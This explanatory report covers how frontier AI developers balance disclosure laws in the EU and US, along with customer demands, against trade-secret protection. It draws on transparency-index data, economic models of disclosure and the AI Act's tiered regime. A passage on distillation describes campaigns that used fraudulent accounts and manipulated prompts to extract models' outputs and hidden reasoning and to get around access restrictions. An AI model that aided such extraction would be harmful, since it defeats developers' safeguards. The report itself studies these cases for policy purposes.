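# How AI developers can meet disclosure laws and customer demands in several jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets

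## What AI developers keep secret and who asks to see it

AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models and sell access to them or release them for others to run. A growing number of outsiders want to know how these models work, what the companies tested before release and how much harm a model could do. The European Union and California have enacted disclosure laws for the most capable models, other governments have rules or guidance, and businesses that buy AI services ask many of the same questions before they sign a contract. A developer may break the law or lose the sale if it discloses too little, but a full explanation of its model may let competitors copy several years of work.

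### How developers build a frontier model, and what they hold back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models. Laws usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. To train one, developers gather text, code and images from the public internet, license more from publishers, draw on records of how people used earlier products, pay people to write examples, and generate more material with existing models. They then filter and mix the data. They also choose an architecture, the mathematical design of the network that will learn from the data. Most large language models use some version of the transformer architecture.

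During pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the data. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, to reduce its prediction errors. Developers count the computation in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations.

A pre-trained network continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. As safeguards, developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use filters to screen questions and answers, and give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives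 before a conversation starts.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they make public. Training data, training computation, and the use and effects of models after release were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index's indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies did withdraw information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but gave no figure in 2025.

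Releasing the weights for anyone to download does not guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all did so with their main models, and they averaged only 30 points. IBM scored 95, so very full disclosure is possible for at least one company. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

### What counts as a trade secret

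A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner does not have to register it. The US federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), requires the information to be valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

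The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a very similar test, though it lists actual secrecy and reasonable steps to preserve it as separate requirements. It also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components. The selection, proportions and filtering of training data can therefore qualify as a trade secret if they are unknown outside the company, even when every website in the dataset is public.

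Publishing information ends its trade secret protection, but disclosing it under a duty of confidence need not. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) counts confidentiality obligations among the measures that show a firm treats information as secret. A developer can therefore often show a regulator or contractor information that it could not publish without losing protection. However, US law does not treat reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper, and a rival that works out a method from a published hint has not misappropriated anything.

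An archived manual of federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the statutory definition "very broad", and in AI it reaches well beyond weights and algorithms. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, lists system prompts, research ideas, business strategies and familiar methods from other industries that a developer has put to a new use. Three of his examples bear directly on safety disclosure:

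- **Test procedures.** A developer might invent a cheap and effective safety test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone. Even a one-line description would then give the secret away.
- **Failed experiments.** A rival that learns which training methods did not work can avoid paying for the same failures.
- **A capability reached.** The bare fact that a model can now do something tells competitors that the goal is attainable and perhaps worth their money. The developer's pursuit of the capability can be a secret as well.

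The definition of a trade secret is broad, but not every claim that information meets it is a good one. Courts often decide whether particular information qualifies only when somebody sues, and Hattingh points out that until then a company has every incentive to treat doubtful material as a trade secret. When a company marks a gap in a published document "trade secret", it is therefore stating its own view.

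### The GPT-4 report

The clearest turning point towards secrecy came in March 2023, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders promised to "freely collaborate" with others. The report described GPT-4 as a transformer pre-trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, further details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

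The GPT-4 report still gave results on dozens of exams, including a score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and included a system card on the model's risks. It also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public test, had accidentally been included in the training data, so OpenAI left that test out of its results. OpenAI included charts to show that it could forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs, some with a ten-thousandth of the computation. The charts plot error against computation, but they measure computation relative to GPT-4's own, which OpenAI set at 1. Readers can therefore check the shape of the curve without learning how many FLOP the model took to train.

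Competition was the stronger of the two stated reasons, according to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In an interview with The Verge reported the day after the launch (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*), he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models grew more powerful. He also said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

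Critics replied that secrecy had a drawback for users. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI said he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Likewise, he said, nobody could tell where GPT-4's gaps were without knowing what was in its training data.

But after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). Yet among the six companies that Wan and colleagues have assessed in every edition of their index, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second to last in 2025.

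### Who asks, and how much each needs to see

Most of what developers say publicly about severe risks appears in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a written policy for assessing and reducing such risks across the company's models. Companies and legislators use other names for it, including "responsible scaling policy" and "safety and security protocol". Hattingh describes the risks as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars, for instance from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A model report, usually published as a "system card" or "model card", covers a single model: what it can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the developer found and what safeguards are in place. Readers look there for evidence that the company followed its safety framework.

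The public, regulators, outside evaluators and customers all ask for this information, but their needs differ even for a single item. Suppose a developer gives its model several hundred questions about the practical handling of dangerous viruses and compares its answers with those of trained virologists. If the model scores higher than the virologists, the developer's safety framework requires the company to add stronger safeguards.

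| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs to see of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including independent researchers and journalists | Whether the developer's account of the risk is believable | What the test measures, the model's score, the human comparison, and what the company did about the result |
| A regulator | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | The public account, the threshold and the reasoning behind it, and often the passages that the public version leaves out |
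| An outside evaluator | Whether the test was sound and the result correct | The questions, the grading method and the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards switched off |
| A customer, such as a drug company | Whether the model suits its product | Which requests the safeguards block, how often they refuse legitimate laboratory questions, and what the customer must control itself |

Publishing the test questions would do harm, because they might teach a would-be attacker something and later models could train on them, after which a high score would mean little. The public doesn't need the questions, but it does need more than a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for describing chemical and biological tests. It exists because many published accounts contain too little for a third party to judge whether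 a test was rigorous. Wan and colleagues found the same weakness across the industry. Companies tend to publish results but say little about method, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Several developers already share much of the detail missing from their public reports with national AI safety institutes and other chosen organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). This keeps the detail from rivals, but it also prevents other experts from finding faults in the tests or suggesting better ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which developers publish information to a clear standard and outside evaluators check their claims. It lists safety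 practices, testing before release and the origin of the data among the areas where outsiders know least.

### Commercial reasons and security reasons

A developer may withhold a detail because a rival would profit from it or because someone could use it to hurt people. OpenAI cited both reasons in one sentence of the GPT-4 report without saying which applied to what. One way to separate them is to ask whether publishing the information would still be dangerous if every competitor already had it. Publishing the proportions of a training dataset normally would not be, so the reason for keeping them secret is commercial. Publishing a working method of getting around a biological safeguard would still be dangerous. Both reasons apply to model weights, since a thief could sell a copy as a product or remove the safeguards and misuse it.

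Legislators also distinguish commercial reasons for secrecy from security reasons. Hattingh examined four state bills from 2025, in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. As then drafted, each allowed a developer to remove passages from its published safety framework to protect trade secrets and, as separate grounds, to protect public safety, national security or cybersecurity. Hattingh argues that developers should not be able to rely on the trade secret ground when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, but should keep the security grounds. He accepts that AI companies hold very valuable secrets and that the law has strong reasons to protect them. US constitutional law also treats trade secrets as a form of property, so a state that forces their publication may face a claim that it has taken property and must pay compensation. If a company explains an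 omission only as "competition and safety", readers cannot tell which of Hattingh's rules should apply.

Security reasons carry more weight now than they did in 2023, much as Sutskever predicted. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic told prospective investors that attackers had already used AI to find software vulnerabilities and write malware (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That strengthens the case for withholding some test details, but not for keeping, for example, a newspaper licensing deal secret.

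Developers may also withhold information to avoid lawsuits. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training data, observers suggested that it feared copyright claims. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that "training data is technology" and that the company withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material. Wanting to avoid lawsuits does not make information a trade secret, though the same information may qualify on other grounds.

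### The position of a safety-focused developer

The conflict is sharper for developers that present safety as their main purpose. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

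A company that wants to study the risks of frontier models and influence how others handle them has to keep building such models, and it needs a lot of revenue to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, Mowshowitz (2026) considers using AI to improve AI the core of the business plan, and notes Anthropic's statement that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Methods for using AI to improve AI are about as commercially sensitive as anything a developer owns, and they are also what an outsider worried about loss of control would most want to examine.

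Being open about risk can also hurt a developer commercially. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus acknowledges its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan describes the company's warning that the resulting dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

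All this gives a safety-focused developer a strong interest in common rules. If it alone publishes how it tests for biological risk, rivals can copy the method and give nothing back, whereas a law requiring every developer to publish would hardly change its relative position. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic was prepared to bring in outside evaluators even if rivals did not, but wanted its other proposals for pacing AI development to bind the whole industry. That preference is consistent with both sincere concern about the risks and ordinary self-interest, and a regulator can judge a proposed rule without knowing which motive came first.

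A safety mission has not so far made developers exceptionally open. In the 2025 index, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and some things that OpenAI didn't, but it still ranked in the middle with the other large American developers. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

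## When disclosure costs a developer its advantage, and when it pays

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why some companies volunteer information that others withhold. Most of this work concerned consumer products and company finances, but it applies well to AI developers because a developer knows far more about its model than customers or regulators do. It also helps explain why a company that publishes little might still want a law that requires everyone to publish more.

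### Why silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that companies will voluntarily reveal their quality if disclosure is free and they cannot get away with lying, perhaps because buyers can check their claims or courts punish false ones.

Suppose each developer knows how reliable its own model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. Customers know only this distribution, and they pay what they expect a model to be worth. If no developer disclosed, customers would value each model at the average, 0.5. Every developer with a model above 0.5 would then gain by proving its reliability. Customers would infer that the remaining models are all below 0.5 and value them at 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by disclosing, which would lower the value customers place on undisclosed models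 to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible model has no reason to disclose.

Unravelling also requires customers to know that the developer has the information, and to draw the right conclusion when it says nothing. In AI, both conditions are often unmet. A developer that never tested its model for biological risk has no result to publish, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from one that ran the test and withheld a bad result. Published results may also lack credibility, because developers often don't describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to check them.

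### What a proprietary cost changes

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because rivals can use information it discloses. A simplified version of his model keeps the same scale from 0 to 1. Call a developer's quality v and the cost of disclosing c. A developer that discloses ends up with v − c. Customers assume that a silent developer has a quality somewhere below a threshold, t, and because every value is equally likely they value it at t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

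t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If the cost is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and four developers in ten stay silent. Customers value each of these silent developers at 0.2. A developer worth 0.7 discloses and keeps 0.5. A developer worth 0.3 stays silent because it would keep only 0.1 by disclosing, less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent. Doubling the cost doubles the share of developers that stay silent, until at a cost of 0.5 even the best developer gains nothing by disclosing and none do.

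Customers can infer less from silence here than in Grossman's and Milgrom's work. A developer at 0.39 has a respectable model but stays silent, as do the developers with the worst models, so customers undervalue it.

A law that forced everyone to disclose would hurt every developer below the threshold. The developer at 0.3 would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The developer at 0.7 would gain nothing, because it already discloses and bears the cost. Verrecchia's model can therefore explain why some companies resist disclosure laws, but not why any company would ask for one. To explain that, a model must let a developer's gain or loss depend on whether its rivals also disclose.

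### How a mandate can help a developer that would not disclose alone

Suppose two developers have each worked out methods for testing and controlling their models. Publishing its methods lowers a developer's payoff by 1, because its rival catches up a little. Reading the rival's methods raises the developer's payoff by 2, because the developer can skip experiments the rival has already run. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

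| | B stays silent | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets +2, B gets −1 |
| **A discloses** | A gets −1, B gets +2 | A gets +1, B gets +1 |

Developer A is better off by 1 if it stays silent, whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a law requiring disclosure can solve. Neither developer has to trust the other, as long as each expects the government to enforce the law.

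A mandate benefits both developers only if each gains more from reading the other's methods than it loses by publishing its own. If the rival's methods were worth only 0.5, a mandate would leave both developers with −0.5. The argument for a mandate is therefore stronger for information such as reports of failed safeguards, which help every developer avoid the same failure. It is weaker for a training recipe, because much of what the reader gains is the lead that the owner loses.

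Rivals that the law does not cover can also cancel the benefit. Suppose there is a third developer, C, that the law does not cover, and that a developer loses 1 for every rival that reads its published work. A and B now each lose 2 by publishing and gain 2 by reading the other's work, for a net gain of 0. C publishes nothing and gains 4 from reading both. C might be a foreign company that sells nothing in the country concerned, or a small domestic one that the law exempts.

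Real rivals sometimes disclose more than C does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that companies with a lot of computing power can copy those with less, especially when the smaller companies release open models. DeepSeek, for example, has introduced new training and architectural techniques. American developers can learn from such work without a law requiring its disclosure.

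### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough test of the theory. Foundation models are large general models on which others can build products. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computation and other resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company responds to problems. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores.

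The average score rose in 2024, from 37 in 2023, but lost most of that gain in 2025. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is loose because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse. Mistral dropped from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31, while IBM and the business software company Writer improved sharply. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

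Secrecy varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size, make-up and availability of training data | 15% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |
| Computation, energy and hardware | 26% |
| Sources of training data | 31% |
| Risks and risk tests | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

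Verrecchia's model predicts much of this. Developers disclose least about the inputs that a rival could copy and most about rules that users need to read anyway. Wan and colleagues also found that the models thought to have used the most computation came from the most secretive developers. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, but the model is small, and competitors at the frontier would learn little from the figure.

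Some companies said they withheld information because it was proprietary. Anthropic gave this reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, using the same sentence each time. Google was more specific about computation, saying that a FLOP figure, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could give competitors an idea of its approach. That is a reasonable argument against publishing all four together, but a weaker one against publishing any one of them alone.

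Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland, which had no commercial lead to protect, released its weights, data and training code.

Developers also withhold information for reasons other than protecting it from competitors. Ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Google said it didn't disclose them because there is no standard way to report them. For training data, Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage openness. Twelve companies published results on what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests at launch. This looks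 more like companies publishing favorable results and withholding unfavorable ones than protecting trade secrets, since capability results help sell a model and risk results may invite lawsuits.

Unravelling has clearly not happened, but the index scores alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they measure what is public and not whether customers think less of a silent company.

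Disclosure does seem to benefit some developers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, computation and other inputs as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more assurance because they take on some of a model's risks (see "What business and government customers ask to see"). The three highest scorers all sell to other businesses, although one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that do.

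### Secrets also leak through the product

A developer can lose know-how even if it publishes nothing. Epoch AI lists several ways this happens, including researchers changing jobs, gossip between laboratories, and rivals reconstructing a method from public clues. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months, some using several times less computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

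Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, is a more direct route. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it to its model Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, and some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already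 given.

OpenAI has made accusations too. In February 2026 it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt to extract its models' internal reasoning, which the company withholds from users. The operators manipulated their interactions with the model rather than breaking into a database or defeating encryption.

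How much distillation helps a rival is disputed. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the outputs than of how much they helped. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 several months after R1.

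Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, he says, would have had a negligible effect. He also says the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that another company's outputs cannot replace this. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that Chinese developers would not suffer greatly if they lost access altogether. Epoch AI takes a middle position in an essay that says distillation might reduce the computation a developer needs several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The evidence,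 which the essay calls "patchy", does not support a much firmer conclusion.

The operators of these campaigns wanted the model's behaviour and got it by sending the model requests, without depending on a system card or a safety framework. Once a model is on sale, keeping its capabilities secret therefore protects the developer less than it seems to. But a model's answers do not directly reveal its training data mixture or the developer's failed experiments, so keeping those secret still gives some protection.

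Openness and secrecy conflict directly over reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before it answers. Wan and colleagues award a point to developers that let users see these traces, which can help outsiders understand how the model reached an answer. But the traces are also excellent material for rivals to train their own models on, a practice called distillation. Google showed Gemini's traces at first but soon hid them, and Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason.

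Some developers may also depend less on secret methods than their reluctance to disclose suggests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's chips and data centres as its "moat", or lasting advantage, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. He was arguing that Chinese models would not undercut OpenAI on price, so he had reason to sound confident. But Epoch AI also considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and rivals cannot gain computing power by reading a published report.

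### Which information is worth most to a rival

The ranking below is a judgement. It draws on what companies guard, what distillers tried to obtain, and what some developers already give away.

| Information | Likely proprietary cost | Reason | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed training methods, code and failed experiments | Very high | A rival could use them immediately. Only IBM released its training code in the 2025 index | How much rivals already know from former employees |
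| Data mixture and filtering | High | Even developers that release weights usually keep these back | How much of the secrecy is really about copyright |
| Full reasoning traces | High | Distillers went to some trouble to extract them | How much computation distillation saves |
| Exact computation, architecture and total cost | Medium | A rival could combine the figures, but outsiders already estimate some of them | Whether any rival has gained from the figures that IBM and Writer published |
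| Safety test methods | Low to medium | A rival could copy a cheap new test, though its own model might become safer as a result | How many tests are new enough to be worth copying |
| Risk thresholds, test results and outlines of safeguards | Low | Seven of the 13 developers in the index published their thresholds | How far bad results cost sales or lead to lawsuits |
| Rules for users and channels for reporting problems | Very low | Users need them, and every developer in the index published rules for users | Very little |

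None of this evidence measures how much a disclosure helps or hurts a developer. Researchers could test this better by following companies before and after they published a particular fact and checking whether rivals adopted the method or customers switched developers. They could start with cases from the 2025 index, in which IBM and Writer began to disclose much more and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

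Secrets near the bottom of the table are the best candidates for compulsory publication, because a developer loses little by disclosing them and outsiders learn something useful. Confidential review makes more sense for secrets near the top, because compulsory publication could destroy much of their value.

### Anthropic's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would apply only to the largest developers, for example those with more than about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the proposal with six state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and a set of international commitments. All nine call for developers to write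 a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary.

The proposal falls mostly in the lower half of the table above. It would have required rivals to publish the kind of safety document that Anthropic already published, without requiring them to disclose training methods. That is roughly what the two-developer example predicts a safety-focused company would want, and Anthropic would have given up very little.

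Critics saw an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry or a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that the state laws it encouraged were damaging start-ups. The worry is sensible, because a company with thousands of employees can easily pay lawyers and engineers to write compliance documents, while the same work might take up much of a ten-person company's year.

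Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company that sells to so many of them. He also pointed out that California's law, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that such laws keep small firms out of the market, because a start-up below the threshold has no documents to write and can read what its larger competitors publish. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that greater transparency can promote competition.

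A size threshold does not address another complaint, that large developers may settle for mild rules to avoid stricter ones. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Of the nine proposals it compared, it ranked Anthropic's among the two lightest, and Anthropic's was the only one without security measures such as protecting model weights from theft. CSIS called that omission surprising because weights are so valuable to developers. But it noted that companies may prefer flexible rules for reasons other than wanting less safety. Its comparison also does not show that Anthropic caused stricter bills to fail.

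Thresholds also have a drawback, because every exempt company, like developer C, can read what others publish while disclosing nothing itself. This matters little while the exempt companies are far behind, but much more if one of them builds a frontier model on a small budget. A revenue threshold could miss such a company, and so could a FLOP threshold if the company trained its model efficiently enough. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that governments be able to update thresholds, and to replace the measure itself if it stops identifying the right companies.

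## What the European Union requires developers to show, and to whom

The main EU law on what AI developers must disclose is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act. Under it, different recipients get different amounts of information about the same model. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, can obtain nearly everything. Companies that build products on a model get what they need to use it properly, and the public gets much less. Margoni and King (2026) call this a "tiered transparency architecture".

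| Recipient | For any general-purpose model | Added for a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation, on request | Notice that the model has reached the threshold, reports of serious incidents and, from companies that signed the Code of Practice, the full safety framework and model report |
| National authorities | Technical documentation, on request | Reports of serious incidents, where appropriate |
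| Downstream providers, which build their own products on the model | Information on what the model can and cannot do (see "What business and government customers ask to see") | No separate document |
| The public | A training-data summary (see "Training-data summaries and the xAI lawsuit over trade secrets") | From companies that signed the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |

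### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act's definition contains no number, but under guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only a guide, and a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess falls outside the rules however much computation its training took.

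The AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

As a rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token of data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the first threshold and far below the second. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the second threshold, so its developer must meet the extra duties as well.

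A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, they may have to tell the Commission about a model before competitors know it exists. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold, so the rules could still apply to a developer that trains its models very efficiently.

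The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that went on the EU market on or after that date. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

### The technical documentation

*Article 53* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date "for the purpose of providing it, upon request". A developer must therefore have the file ready, but doesn't have to send it until the AI Office or a national authority asks. Developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence don't need this file unless the model poses systemic risk.

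Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and filtered it, and how much there was
- the computation, training time and energy used.

Developers of systemic-risk models must also document their test methods and results, and describe any attempts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI left much of the first list out of its GPT-4 report. EU law still allows a developer to withhold everything on that list from the public, except what belongs in the training-data summary, but not from the AI Office.

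The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. National authorities receive less precise information for some entries. For example, they receive training computation as an order of magnitude, while the AI Office receives it to two significant digits. Companies that sign the chapter promise to keep the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

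### The safety framework and the model report

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

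The Code, unlike the Act, prescribes particular documents for this work. Each company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. By the time a new model goes on the EU market, the company must normally also submit a model report with the risk assessment, the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It may redact the report only where national security law requires, and it may not withhold anything from the AI Office as a trade secret.

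The public version can contain much less. Companies publish summaries of the two documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. They don't need to publish a summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. In the earlier example of the virology test, the public might read only that the company had tested for biological risk and added safeguards. The company is the first to judge what is necessary, so two developers with similar models could publish quite different amounts.

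Filings to the AI Office are confidential, so a developer loses little by sending its methods but cannot learn from its rivals' filings. A safety-focused developer still benefits because the regulator can hold its competitors to the same standard.

### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

Signing a code of practice is voluntary. Under the European Commission's text of Article 53, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Only following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

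In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories to the Code kept their commitments. It expected other companies to explain their own measures, for example by comparing them with the Code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

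xAI thus avoided the two chapters that deal most directly with training data and model design. That protects its secrets less than it might seem to, because Article 53 still requires the documentation and the AI Office can still demand it. Similarly, Meta has not promised to file an unredacted model report, but it would have to supply much of the same information if the AI Office formally requested it.

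### How the Act protects secrets, and where the protection is uncertain

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

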